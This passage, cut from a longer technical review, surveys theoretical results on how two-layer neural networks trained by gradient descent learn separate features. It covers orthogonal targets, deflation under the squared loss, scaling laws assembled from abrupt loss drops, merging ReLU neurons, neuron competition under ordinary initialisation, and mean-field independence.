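| Quantity | Condition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Starting length | d^(−C) | Neurons align before they push on each other |
| Number of targets | P ≤ d^c for a small c | No near-ties between neurons or between targets |
| Width | m of order P log P | Every target has a well-placed neuron left |
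| Step size | a_min d^(−k/2) / (a power of P) | Noise does not change which neuron leads |

Here a_min is the smallest strength. The argument fails for starting lengths near 1.

**Number of targets.** The matching is predictable only if no two competing scores are almost equal. With many neurons and targets, some near-ties are likely, and the proof guarantees only relative gaps of order 1/(m²P). Treating the neurons as independent introduces errors that must be smaller than these gaps, and the errors shrink slowly as d grows. With equal strengths, the theorem's explicit bound requires d to be at least about P²⁸, which for ten targets is 10²⁸ dimensions, far more than any real network has. The mechanism seems to work with far more targets than the proof allows. Ren and colleagues simulated 1,024 targets in 2,048 dimensions and found a loss curve roughly like the predicted one, although they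 used exact gradients instead of SGD.

**Width.** Şimşek and colleagues also used around P log P neurons, because neurons that never interact can align with the same target (the coupon-collector problem). Deflation eases this problem, since a neuron that doesn't end up aligned with one target can still align with another. But a target that the student learns late needs a neuron with a decent starting overlap, and the best ones may already have aligned with earlier targets. In the proof, each well-placed neuron has at most a P/(m − P) chance of already being used. If m is at least 4P log(P/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, it is very unlikely that the log(P/δ) best neurons for any target are all used, so every target very likely gets a neuron with a squared overlap of at least (log P)/d. Without spare neurons, the last target would depend on the only neuron left, and if that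 neuron's squared overlap started at 0.01/d, learning would take 100 times as long as from 1/d.

For k = 4 and step size η, the noise from using a single example changes z by about η/√d at each step. These changes partly cancel, so over N steps they add up to about η√(N/d). Learning takes about d/(ηa) steps, which gives a total of √(η/a). If the leading neuron is ahead by a fraction δ of its squared overlap, the noise must stay below δ/d, so η must be below about aδ²/d².

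For a single neuron, the 2020 analysis by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath could allow noise of up to half the starting value, because the neuron only had to arrive. Here the neurons must also arrive in the right order, so the noise must be smaller. With a = 1, d = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the step size is about 10⁻⁸, and the 43 time units in the first table take about 4 billion examples. In general, the number of examples grows as d^(k−1)/a_min² times a power of P.

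### How abrupt steps add up to a smooth curve

For each target, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. But large models often show a scaling law, in which the loss declines smoothly as a power of training time, data or model size. Earlier work proposed that this smooth curve is the sum of many abrupt ones, but it assumed that the network learns its tasks separately. Ren and colleagues derive this separation from the training dynamics.

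Suppose that a_p = 1/p, up to a common factor, and that every target has a neuron with the same starting overlap. The time needed to learn target p is proportional to 1/a_p = p. If target 1 takes one unit of time, the student has learned exactly p targets at time p. Each learned target removes a_p² = 1/p² from the loss, so what remains is

1/(p+1)² + 1/(p+2)² + … ≈ 1/p

The loss is therefore roughly proportional to 1/t. It starts at 1.645, and the single drops soon become too small to notice:

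| Time, and number of targets learned | Remaining loss | Size of the latest drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.645 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.395 | 39% |
| 5 | 0.181 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1% |

If the target strengths are a_p = p^(−β) with β above 1/2, the student takes time p^β to learn target p. By time t it has learned about t^(1/β) targets, and the remaining loss is proportional to t^(−(2β−1)/β). Random differences in the starting overlaps change this only slightly.

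A student with m neurons learns roughly the m strongest targets, up to a logarithmic factor, so its loss cannot fall below order m^(1−2β). If training compute is measured as width times steps, the best use of a budget is to stop training each student around when it runs out of neurons. For β = 1, the best width then grows as the square root of the budget, and the loss falls as one over that square root. For β = 0.8, the theory predicts that the loss falls as the budget to the power −1/3. The simulations with 1,024 targets gave a slightly steeper slope, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the finite number of targets.

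The loss falls more slowly with data than with training time, because weak targets need smaller steps. With β = 1, learning ten times as many targets takes ten times the training time at a tenth of the step size, and so 100 times as many examples. If the step size is tuned to the number of examples n, the loss falls as 1/√n.

The power law in the loss comes from the power law in the strengths, which is an assumption about the target. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) also uses such targets and cites word frequencies and the spectrum of natural images as evidence that power laws are common in data. This evidence makes the assumption plausible but doesn't show that a language model's skills behave like perpendicular neurons with power-law strengths.

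### The cost of leaving deflation out

Oko, Song and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Learning sum of diverse features* that a network can learn a sum of many features, under assumptions that are looser in several ways. The M target directions need only be nearly perpendicular, with overlaps below about 1/M. Random directions satisfy this when M is well below √d. Each direction can have its own polynomial activation, which the student does not need to know, as long as all the activations have the same information exponent p > 2. The training labels can be noisy.

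This result requires a less natural training procedure. The procedure first trains the incoming weights on the correlation loss, which rules out deflation, and then fits the outgoing weights separately. The student learns the directions from about M d^(p−1) examples. In a simulation with 16 targets in 64 dimensions, some of the 8,192 ReLU neurons each aligned almost perfectly with a single target after a million steps. A similar network trained in the lazy regime showed no alignment.

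Without deflation, though, learning weak targets can take a very large number of neurons. Suppose p = 4 and one target pulls only a tenth as hard as each of M others. A neuron converges to the weak target only if its initial squared overlap with that target is more than ten times its largest squared overlap with the strong ones. That largest value is typically about (2 ln M)/d, and the chance that a given squared overlap exceeds ten times as much is about M⁻¹⁰. The student therefore needs about M¹⁰ neurons for one to reach the weak target, which is ten billion for M = 10. The width in Oko and colleagues' theorem grows in the same way, with an exponent that increases with the ratio between the strongest and weakest targets.

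Under the squared loss, the strong targets drop out of the residual one after another as they are learned, so a neuron with no strong target left to fit can align with the weak one. This is why Ren and colleagues can allow very unequal strengths with a width of only about P log P. Making the neurons completely independent simplifies the proof but makes learning much less efficient in this setting.

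### Quadratic activations, where single neurons need not align

The mechanism changes at exponent 2. With the quadratic activation h₂ and two target features of equal strength along the first two coordinates, the target function is x₁² + x₂², up to constants. This equals the sum of the squares of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2, or of the coordinates along any other pair of perpendicular directions in that plane. Because every such pair gives the same function, no algorithm can recover the original directions from the data, and a student can learn only the plane they span.

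Unequal strengths remove this ambiguity from the target but not from the student. The function 2x₁² + x₂² has two definite directions, which are the eigenvectors of a matrix. A student with neurons along those directions can represent it, but so can a student with weight vectors (1, 0.71) and (1, −0.71), since

(x₁ + x₂/√2)² + (x₁ − x₂/√2)² = 2x₁² + x₂²

These two neurons have an overlap of 1/3 and neither lies along a target direction, so the student has fitted the target perfectly without any specialisation. Conversely, a quadratic teacher with overlapping neurons always computes the same function, up to a constant, as some teacher with perpendicular neurons. For quadratic activations, the angles between individual neurons are therefore weak evidence of what the network has learned.

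In *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) therefore measure how much of each target direction lies in the span of the student's weight vectors. They prove that each direction enters this span abruptly, at a time proportional to (log d)/a_p, so power-law strengths again produce a power-law loss with the same exponent as above. A short final stage of training can then rotate the neurons onto single directions.

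The proof by Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues has to handle neurons that interact. It tracks a matrix that records how the subspace overlaps with the target directions. If the matrix starts out diagonal, it stays diagonal, and each entry follows an S-shaped curve like that of a mode in a deep linear network. A random start is not diagonal, but they show that two diagonal, decoupled trajectories bound the true one from above and below throughout training, and that these bounds converge as d grows.

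Even a small higher-degree part in the activation can let neurons learn the individual target directions again. In *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models*, Ren and Lee (2024) studied activations such as h₂ + h₄, with equal strengths and the correlation loss. The degree-2 part first rotates each neuron towards the subspace spanned by the P target directions. It multiplies the neuron's overlaps with all of them by the same factor, so the direction with the largest overlap at the start keeps its lead. The higher-degree part then amplifies that lead, as in the race between two neurons, but starting from overlaps of about 1/√P, which are much larger than 1/√d.

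This reduces the number of examples the student needs from about P d^(L−1), when the degree-2 part is missing, to about d P^(L−1), where L is the degree of the higher part. For L = 4 and ten targets in 1,000 dimensions, the number falls from about ten billion to about a million. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, find that networks with ordinary starting weights and a width proportional to the dimension learn in a similar order, with the quadratic part before the single directions.

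### Fewer examples than a kernel method

Because online SGD never reuses an example, the average loss on the next one is the error on new data. Generalisation is then a matter of how many examples the student needs to reach a low error. The natural comparison is with kernel methods, which include networks in the lazy regime.

To learn a polynomial of degree q, a kernel method that treats all input directions alike needs about d^q examples, roughly one for each coefficient that such a polynomial could have. A network that learns features first finds the few directions that matter, and the cost of that depends on the information exponent:

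| Target | Feature learning | Kernel method |
|---|---|---|
| M directions, exponent p, degree q | M d^(p−1) | d^q |
| 10 directions, exponent 4, degree 4, d = 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| 10 directions, exponent 4, degree 6, d = 1,000 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁸ |
| Quadratic, strengths falling faster than p^(−1/2) | d | d² |

The first three rows use the bound from Oko and colleagues, and the last row uses the bound from Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues. All rows omit constants and logarithms. The quadratic advantage shrinks when there are many equally strong directions. With r such directions, the student needs about d·r examples, which is again of order d² if r is proportional to d. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this is because the target itself then has about d² coefficients to recover.

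These gaps show the value of learning features, but they are weaker evidence for the value of orthogonality, because a target with only one direction shows the same kind of gap. Orthogonality among the target's directions makes it feasible to learn many of them. Without it, as Ren and colleagues note, sums of many neurons can be computationally hard to learn. The theorems give no reason to force the student's weight vectors to be perpendicular too, and spare neurons do no harm whatever their direction.

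Once different neurons have aligned with different features, the network can also learn related tasks from fewer examples. Oko and colleagues consider a new task that depends on only M̃ of the M learned directions, possibly through different activations. Retraining just the outgoing weights, with a penalty that favours using few neurons, takes a number of examples roughly proportional to M̃ and otherwise almost independent of the dimension. A student that had learned only the subspace these directions span would still have to learn a general function of M variables, which can take about M^q examples for a polynomial of degree q.

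SGD probably uses more examples than necessary to learn these targets. Oko and colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that use only approximate correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs. The bound corresponds to about M d^(p/2) examples, which for p = 4 is smaller than the SGD requirement by a factor of d. For targets with a few directions, transforming the labels first can reduce the number of examples much further. With many directions that method can fail, because the transformation acts on the whole sum and not on each feature separately. When M grows as any fixed power of d, even algorithms that may transform the labels can need a number of examples that grows as an arbitrarily high power of d, depending on the polynomial activation, although the target directions are almost perpendicular.

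## Target features that overlap, and neurons that merge before they separate

The proofs in the previous section assume that the target's directions are perpendicular or nearly so, and that its activation has no degree-1 part. When either assumption fails, neurons that move independently can all converge to the average of the target directions.

### How much overlap independent neurons tolerate

Şimşek and colleagues, whose neurons train under the correlation loss and so never affect one another, also studied targets whose directions lean toward each other. They gave every pair of the k target directions the same positive overlap β, as if k perpendicular directions had all tilted toward one shared direction. For the activation h_p, each neuron w then turns so as to increase

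(w · v₁)ᵖ + (w · v₂)ᵖ + … + (w · v_k)ᵖ

By symmetry, the turning forces on a neuron cancel at the average of the target directions. To see whether this balance is stable, turn the neuron away from the average by a small angle θ, toward some targets and away from others. The sum changes in proportion to

θ² × [(p − 1)(1 − β) − (1 + (k − 1)β)]

The first term is a gain. Some overlaps rise and others fall, and the power p makes the rises count for more. The second term is a cost, because leaving the average also shrinks the neuron's overlap with the targets as a group. If the gain is larger, the average is a saddle and the neuron moves on toward a single target. If the cost is larger, the average is a minimum of the loss and the neuron returns to it. The two are equal at the threshold

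β_c = c/(c + k), with c = p − 2

| Number of targets | Threshold for degree 3 | Threshold for degree 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 (71 degrees) | 0.50 (60 degrees) |
| 10 | 0.091 (85 degrees) | 0.17 (80 degrees) |
| 100 | 0.0099 (89.4 degrees) | 0.020 (88.9 degrees) |

The constant c grows with the degree because a higher power gives more weight to one large overlap than to many moderate ones. The tolerable overlap shrinks as the number of targets k increases, because the penalty grows with k and the gain does not. For degree 3 and β = 0.1, the gain is 1.8, while the penalty is 1.1 with two targets and 1.9 with ten, since each target then overlaps with nine others. With ten targets, the average therefore attracts nearby neurons even though the targets are 84 degrees apart. Random target directions are less prone to this than the table suggests, because their overlaps have both signs and largely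 cancel.

The threshold describes behaviour only near the average. In the example with ten targets, a neuron aligned with a single target still scores higher on the sum (1.01) than one at the average (0.83), so a neuron that starts near a target stays near it. But in simulations with overlaps of 0.2 and 0.3, neurons moved to the average as Şimşek and colleagues raised the number of targets to 20.

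Below the threshold, overlap still pulls neurons off their targets. For two targets of degree 3, maximising the sum gives the exact resting point:

| Overlap of the two targets | Angle from the average to each target | Angle from the average to the neuron's resting point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.1 | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| 0.2 | 39.2 | 35.3 |
| 0.3 | 36.3 | 20.7 |
| 1/3 | 35.3 | 0 |

At an overlap of 0.3, the neuron stops 16 degrees short of its target. Adding neurons doesn't help, because without interactions each of them makes the same error.

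### Two ReLU neurons that merge first

At degree 2, c is zero, so any positive overlap makes the average a minimum. A degree-1 part, which the ReLU has, favours the average even when the targets are perpendicular, because w · v₁ + w · v₂ = w · (v₁ + v₂). *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences in the smallest possible case. The target is ReLU(v₁ · x) + ReLU(v₂ · x), where v₁ and v₂ are unit vectors at most 90 degrees apart. The student has the same form, and gradient flow on the squared loss trains its two weight vectors from small initial values.

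The degree-1 part of this target is ½(v₁ + v₂) · x, which varies only along the bisector of the two directions. The difference v₁ − v₂, which distinguishes the two targets, first appears at degree 2. For perpendicular targets and a random start in 1,000 dimensions, the degree-1 part pulls about 50 times as strongly as the degree-2 part, so both neurons turn toward the bisector.

Li and colleagues also prove a more general result for the correlation loss. If all the ReLU targets are at the same angle to one another, up to 90 degrees, the best direction for every student neuron is the average of the target directions, regardless of the number of targets or neurons. Neurons that do not interact would therefore all learn the same direction, even when the target features are perpendicular.

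Under the squared loss, the two neurons turn toward the bisector while they are still tiny and then grow along it. They approach a saddle at which their lengths add up to

r₊ = (2/π) × [(π − α/2) cos(α/2) + sin(α/2)]

where α is the angle between the targets in radians. For perpendicular targets this is about 1.51, or 0.76 for each neuron if they are equally long. The merged pair computes the same function as a single neuron, and that function already removes 87% of the initial loss.

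From almost every start, gradient flow avoids getting stuck at this saddle and ends at the global minimum. Li and colleagues classify every point at which the gradient is zero and both neurons have non-zero length. Each point is either the global minimum, where the neurons match the two targets, or a saddle. At some saddles, both neurons lie on the line through the bisector. At the others, they lean out of the plane of the targets, at equal angles on opposite sides. The classification settles a 2017 conjecture by Tian for angles up to 90 degrees, but it does not carry over to larger networks. Şimşek and colleagues cite 2018 simulations by Safran and Shamir in which gradient flow could fail once student and teacher both had six or more ReLU neurons.

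### The push that separates them

The neurons separate because they push on each other, which the correlation loss leaves out. Suppose they have equal length r and lie in the plane of the targets, at the same small angle on either side of the bisector. The pull from the targets closes this angle at a rate proportional to 1/r, and the push between the neurons opens it at rate 1. For perpendicular targets, the equations of Li and colleagues give these rates:

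| Length of each neuron | Closing rate, from the targets | Opening rate, from the other neuron | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30.5 | 1 | closes at 29.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.05 | 1 | closes at 2.05 |
| 0.31 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 0.76 | 0.40 | 1 | opens at 0.60 |

The angle between the neurons starts to grow when they reach about 40% of their merged length. At the saddle, a split within the plane of the targets grows twice as fast as one in any direction outside it, so the neurons mostly separate toward the targets.

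The two weight vectors start nearly perpendicular, become nearly parallel while the neurons hardly affect each other, and end up perpendicular again once the neurons interact and specialise. This order is the reverse of what one might expect from independent neurons. The final right angle comes from the targets, not from the random initialisation.

How long they stay merged depends on how far apart they start along v₁ − v₂. Call this starting difference δ, and let r₀ be their average starting length. While their lengths grow by a factor of about 1/r₀, the difference grows only by about (1/r₀)^μ, where μ is the opening rate at the saddle (0.60 for perpendicular targets). From then on the difference grows exponentially at rate μ, so it becomes noticeable at about time

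T = (1/μ) ln(r₀^μ / δ)

Li and colleagues prove this formula up to a bounded error. With random starting weights of a fixed size, T grows with the dimension d as ½ ln d, so multiplying d by 1,000 delays the split by only about 3.5 time units. In their simulations from random starts, T grew at about this rate, and the time from the split to the final solution hardly depended on d.

The proof assumes that, at the start, the neurons' lengths are similar and well below 1/√d, and δ is not unusually small. It also assumes that both neurons have a positive component along the bisector and that their components along v₁ − v₂ have opposite signs. Only one random start in eight meets these sign conditions. For other starts, Li and colleagues prove that the neurons almost always separate eventually, but they don't bound how long this takes. The analysis also uses exact gradients, so it doesn't establish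 how many examples SGD would need.

### The plateau in earlier work

Physicists had studied this kind of merging since the 1990s. In *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, Saad and Solla gave an analytic solution for two-layer networks trained with online SGD. The solution tracks the dot products between weight vectors instead of the weights themselves, and it becomes exact as the input dimension grows. A student with four neurons learning four targets in 784 dimensions has 3,136 incoming weights, but 26 dot products (16 between student and target neurons, 10 among the student's own) are enough to describe its progress.

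Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* that these equations predict the dot products with an error of order 1/√d if the activations are smooth and bounded and the number of examples is a fixed multiple of the dimension d.

In these networks, the outgoing weights stay fixed at 1 and the activation is usually erf, an S-shaped function. The error on new data first falls to a long plateau, where every student neuron has roughly the same overlap with every target. The neurons then specialise, each aligning with one target, and the error drops sharply. Erf has a degree-1 part, so it favours the average at first, as the ReLU does. Goldt and colleagues started the erf networks from weights of ordinary size, so the plateau does not depend on small initialisation.

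*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) reports that the plateau's length is proportional to the number of student neurons, while its height depends on the number of targets, not the number of student neurons. In one example with four student neurons and two targets, two neurons aligned with each target after the plateau.

Specialisation can also depend on the amount of data. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* analyses networks that have settled into equilibrium on a fixed set of training examples. The neurons specialise only if the number of examples exceeds a critical value. As that number increases, the change is gradual in networks with two neurons and abrupt in networks with three or more.

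### Fewer neurons than targets

A student with fewer neurons than the target can't give each target direction its own neuron. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) studied this case for k perpendicular, equally strong erf targets and n student neurons with trainable outgoing weights. They considered arrangements in which each neuron either copies one target or approximates a group of targets as well as a single neuron can. They proved that in the best such arrangement, n − 1 neurons each copy a target and the last one averages the rest.

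With eight targets and four neurons, their formula gives a squared error of 0.07 for this arrangement, compared with 2.67 for a network that outputs zero. If each neuron instead copied one target exactly, the error would be 1.33. A single neuron can approximate the sum of five targets because the degree-1 part of erf accounts for about 95% of its variance. The averaging neuron has an incoming vector of length 1/3 and an outgoing weight of 5. The short incoming vector keeps the neuron in the nearly linear part of the S-curve for most inputs, where it can reproduce the sum of the five degree-1 parts.

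The weight vectors in this solution are exactly perpendicular, because the average of the remaining targets is perpendicular to each copied target. But one neuron mixes five features, so perpendicular weights do not show that each neuron represents a single feature.

Gradient flow does not always find the better arrangement. The 2023 simulations used 20 random starts for each size of network. In the larger students, of 8 to 16 neurons, the outcome depended on the ratio n/k:

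| Neurons per target | Where gradient flow ended | Arrangement with the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | Copies plus one average | Copies plus one average |
| 0.46 to 0.6 | Either one | Copies plus one average |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | Approximate copies only | Copies plus one average |
| Above about 0.75 | Approximate copies only | Approximate copies only |

So between 0.6 and 0.75, every run ended in the worse of the two solutions. ReLU networks gave similar results, although their neurons deviated somewhat from exact copies and averages.

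### Several neurons on one target

When the student has more neurons than there are targets, several neurons can share a target. For ReLU neurons this doesn't reduce accuracy, because two parallel neurons of lengths 0.3 and 0.7 together compute the same function as one of length 1.

In *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025) analysed how this sharing comes about for perpendicular ReLU targets of equal length. Each neuron first aligns with its nearest target. The neurons around each target then grow until their lengths add up to the target's. Finally, the loss falls to zero at least as fast as 1/T³, where T is the number of further steps. Each neuron's final length is between a quarter of and four times an equal share of its target's length.

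The proof assumes weak recovery, meaning that each neuron already has a clear overlap with one target and is nearly perpendicular to all the others. Reaching that state is the hardest part, and the proof doesn't cover it. A random start in high dimensions doesn't satisfy the assumption, because each neuron is nearly perpendicular to every target. The merged state in the two-neuron example doesn't satisfy it either, because both neurons are 45 degrees from both targets. The proof also assumes that the neurons are spread fairly evenly over the targets.

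The final rate is slow because several neurons share one target. Suppose two neurons lie at a small angle ε on either side of their target and their weight vectors add up to it exactly. Their combined output is wrong only for inputs that activate one neuron and not the other. A fraction of order ε of inputs do this, and the error on them is also of order ε, so the loss is of order ε³. Its gradient in ε is then of order ε², so ε shrinks roughly as 1/T and the loss as 1/T³. The network's predictions can therefore be very accurate while the neurons are still visibly misaligned with the feature they share.

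This last stage can succeed even if the targets are not perpendicular. Zhou and Ge (2024), in *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, assume only that some minimum angle separates the target directions and that the loss is already low. They train with weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, and halve the penalty at each stage. As the loss goes to zero, every neuron either aligns exactly with one target or vanishes.

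Weight decay matters because the neurons' outgoing weights can have either sign. Two neurons with the same incoming vector and opposite outgoing weights cancel, so shrinking both together doesn't reduce the squared loss. Weight decay removes such pairs and also favours solutions that concentrate the weights on few directions.

Zhou and Ge also avoid the merging stage. They subtract the constant and degree-1 parts of the target before training, take one gradient step on the incoming weights, and then fit the outgoing weights separately to reduce the loss. They say that proving convergence when both layers train together throughout is an open problem.

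Their result shows how much exact alignment reduces the width a network needs. If the network has found only the subspace spanned by r target directions, that width grows as a power of one over the desired error, with an exponent proportional to r. If the neurons also align with the individual directions, the necessary width depends only on the target, and further training can make the error as small as desired.

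Noisy labels can turn spare neurons into a disadvantage. Goldt and colleagues trained only the incoming weights of erf networks on such labels. Some neurons specialised, and the surplus ones had no target left to learn but still picked up noise. For a small step size η and noise variance s², the final error on new data was

(s²η / 2π) × (number of surplus neurons + number of targets / √3)

With two targets, a five-neuron student has about 3.6 times the error of a two-neuron student, although its specialised neurons have learned the same features. When Goldt and colleagues also trained the outgoing weights, extra neurons reduced the error of erf networks. The evidence suggested that the larger networks averaged several noisy estimates of the same target.

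## Ordinary initialisation and very wide networks, where neurons compete

Many of the proofs so far rely on starting weights so small that the neurons barely interact while they turn toward their targets. In practice, networks usually start with larger weights, so their neurons affect each other almost from the first step. Zhou and colleagues studied this case and found that their network still learns perpendicular features in a definite order, but part of it can now grow only if another part shrinks.

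Their target is a sum of r neurons with perpendicular directions and equal strengths. With a suitable choice of axes, these directions are the first r coordinate axes. The student has m neurons and computes

f(x) = (1/m) Σᵢ |wᵢ|² σ(ŵᵢ · x)

Each weight vector starts in a random direction with a length of about 1. The vectors all train together on the squared loss, with weight decay. The activation is even, for example σ(z) = |z|. It has a degree-2 part, unlike the activations in the small-start proof by Ren and colleagues, and this part changes what the network learns first.

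### Splitting the loss by degree

Call |wᵢ|² the mass of neuron i. For Gaussian inputs, the average loss depends on the weights only through the moment tensors

T_k = (1/m) Σᵢ |wᵢ|² ŵᵢ^(⊗k)

where u^(⊗k) is the array of all products of k coordinates of u. T₀ is a single number, the average mass per neuron. T₂ is a matrix whose diagonal entries give the mass along each axis. T₄ has four indices and separates two cases that look alike in T₂: a few neurons pointing along an axis, and many neurons leaning slightly toward it. If T*_k is the corresponding tensor of the target, the loss is

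L = ½ Σ_k c_k² ‖T_k − T*_k‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each degree therefore has its own share of the loss. The table gives these shares for σ(z) = |z| and 20 targets, with the time scales from the theorem (logarithms left out):

| Degree | Loss if the network outputs zero | Learned by time | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 1/r | The target's mean |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1 | The subspace of the target directions |
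| 4 and above | 0.45 | r | The single directions |

A network can remove more than 99% of this loss before any neuron has aligned with a single feature, so a low loss here is weak evidence that neurons have specialised.

### Mean, subspace, single directions

At the start T₀ is about 1, while the target's value is r. The degree-0 term dominates, and every neuron follows

dw/dt ≈ [2c₀²(r − T₀) − λ] w

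where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The bracket is the same for all neurons, so they grow by the same factor and keep their directions. T₀ approaches r after a time of about (log r)/r. Right angles between the neurons do nothing to weaken this degree-0 interaction.

The degree-2 term then favours mass along the r target axes over mass along the other d − r axes. Since T₀ is already close to its final value, mass can increase along the target axes only if it decreases along the others. After a time of order log d, nearly all of each neuron's length lies in the target subspace, but the neuron's direction within that subspace has hardly changed.

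This makes the neurons less orthogonal. As the error falls, their typical overlap rises from 1/√d to 1/√r, or from 0.03 to 0.22 with 20 targets in 1,000 dimensions.

As with the quadratic networks discussed earlier, the degree-2 part cannot separate the individual directions, so separating them depends on the higher degrees. The higher degrees start the same kind of race as under a small initialisation. The best-placed neuron for each target now starts with a squared overlap of about 2 log(m)/r and aligns after a time of order r/log m.

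The neurons' directions evolve almost independently during this race, even though the output is far from negligible. This is because the remaining errors of degree 0 and 2 are nearly equal along all the target axes, and such errors change a neuron's length without turning it within the subspace. The lengths stay coupled, so only the approximate independence of directions carries over from the small-start theory.

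Most neurons never align with anything. The few that do still have little mass when the competition ends, but they then grow while the rest shrink. The output is scaled by 1/m, so for one neuron out of 250 to represent a target alone, its mass would have to rise from about 1 to 250.

### A worked example of competition

Both transfers, into the subspace and then into the aligned neurons, follow a pair of equations of the Lotka–Volterra type, which ecologists use for species that share a food supply:

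dp/dt = p [A(1 − p − Bq) − λ + κ(1 − p)]

dq/dt = q [A(1 − p − Bq) − λ]

Here p is the favoured mass and q is the competing mass. The term with A keeps the total near its limit, and κ is the advantage that the favoured mass gets from the degree now being learned. Take the constants that Zhou and colleagues use for illustration, A = 10, B = κ = 1 and λ = 0.1, and start with 5% of the mass in the favoured part:

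| Time | Favoured mass p | Competing mass q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 25 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The total stays within about 2% of 1 throughout. If p were zero, q would settle at 0.99, so q shrinks only because p uses up the shared total. The ratio q/p falls at the relative rate κ(1 − p), so the transfer slows as p approaches 1.

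Weight decay holds p slightly below 1, at 0.991 in this example, so the advantage never disappears and q eventually decays exponentially. Without weight decay, q falls only as 1/t. By time 1,000 it would be about one thousandth, compared with about one millionth with weight decay.

Under a small initialisation there is almost no competing mass and the favoured part simply amplifies itself, so analyses of that case do not capture the competition.

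Gerbelot and Mourrat (2026), in *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, studied an infinitely wide network whose outgoing weights train 1/ε times faster than its incoming ones. The target depends on a single direction through an unknown activation. They proved that the network learns the target's constant part in a time of order ε log(1/ε) and its linear part in a time of order √ε log(1/ε), as Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had conjectured.

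Gerbelot and Mourrat showed that the network has to preserve the parts it has already learned while it learns the next one, whereas the earlier work had treated the quadratic part as if those parts no longer mattered. In their simulations, a small fraction of the neurons grew strongly and the rest rearranged in a way that kept the constant and linear parts in place. So learned parts can still couple the neurons even when the error in those parts is close to zero.

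### Conditions and limits of the theorem

The theorem of Zhou and colleagues applies only when the number of targets, r, is between roughly log² d and log³ d, with further logarithmic factors at both ends. If these factors are taken literally, no r satisfies both bounds, apart from toy cases, until d has several hundred thousand digits. The theorem also requires at least d³ neurons and slightly more than d³ examples (d^(3+c) for a small constant c).

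These conditions are sufficient but probably far from necessary. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network with 100 input dimensions (so d³ is a million), 20 targets, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples. The loss fell in the predicted order, and the mass moved first into the target subspace and then into the aligned neurons.

That experiment used ordinary gradient descent, whereas the proof briefly modifies gradient flow. Once the directions are found, the proof multiplies the step size of the large neurons by m for a time of about (log m)/m. Without this change, some targets would temporarily have more aligned mass than others. The degree-2 error would then differ between directions and could turn the neurons that are still spread out. Weight decay leaves the aligned neurons slightly too short, so the proof also switches it off at the end.

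The sample bound is low enough to show that the network needs fewer examples than kernel methods, which need more than any fixed power of d for these targets. But it is high compared with other feature-learning results. For ten targets in 1,000 dimensions, d³ is a billion, compared with about a million for Ren and Lee's procedure, which avoids the competition by using the correlation loss.

### Statistical independence in the infinite-width limit

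Very wide networks have a different kind of independence, which does not require weak interactions. In the student above, each neuron contributes a share of order 1/m to the output. As m grows, the individual shares shrink but their sum does not. The mean-field limit replaces the list of neurons with a density ρ over the space of weight vectors, much as physics describes a gas by its density instead of its molecules. Each neuron then moves according to

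dw/dt = v(w, ρ)

where the velocity v depends on the neuron's own position and on the whole density.

Each neuron starts at a random position, but with infinitely many neurons, their density changes over training in the same way for every random initialisation. A neuron's position therefore depends only on its own starting point and on how this density changes, so two neurons that start independently stay independent.

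Mathematicians call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means statistical independence. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) states it as a condition on pairs of neurons. For any continuous functions ψ₁ and ψ₂, the average of ψ₁(w)ψ₂(w′) over pairs must approach the product of the separate averages as m grows.

Decoupled dynamics is a stronger property than near-independence between pairs of neurons. If neurons are decoupled, removing all the others leaves a neuron's path unchanged. In the mean-field limit, removing one other neuron has no effect, but removing half of them would change the output and hence the force on every remaining neuron. For example, all the neurons compete for mass, yet any two of them are nearly independent in a very wide network.

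Neurons can also be statistically independent without being orthogonal. Glasgow and colleagues analyse neurons of fixed length that learn a single target direction with an even activation. The neurons remain independent throughout, even though they start nearly perpendicular and end up on the line through the target, where every overlap is close to 1 or −1.

### How long a finite network follows the limit

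A network with m neurons starts with a squared output error of order 1/m relative to an infinitely wide network, and the standard bounds allow training to amplify this error to e^T/m over a time T. This growth is manageable if T is of order log d, since e^(log d) is only d. Mahankali and colleagues (2023) used a finer bound to handle training times of this order for certain degree-4 polynomials. But for a single direction with information exponent k, T is of order d^(k/2−1). With k = 4 and d = 1,000, a bound of the form e^T would require about 10⁴³⁴ neurons.

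Adding noise to the gradient gives bounds that hold for all times, but Glasgow and colleagues point out that the exponential factor then reappears in the training time.

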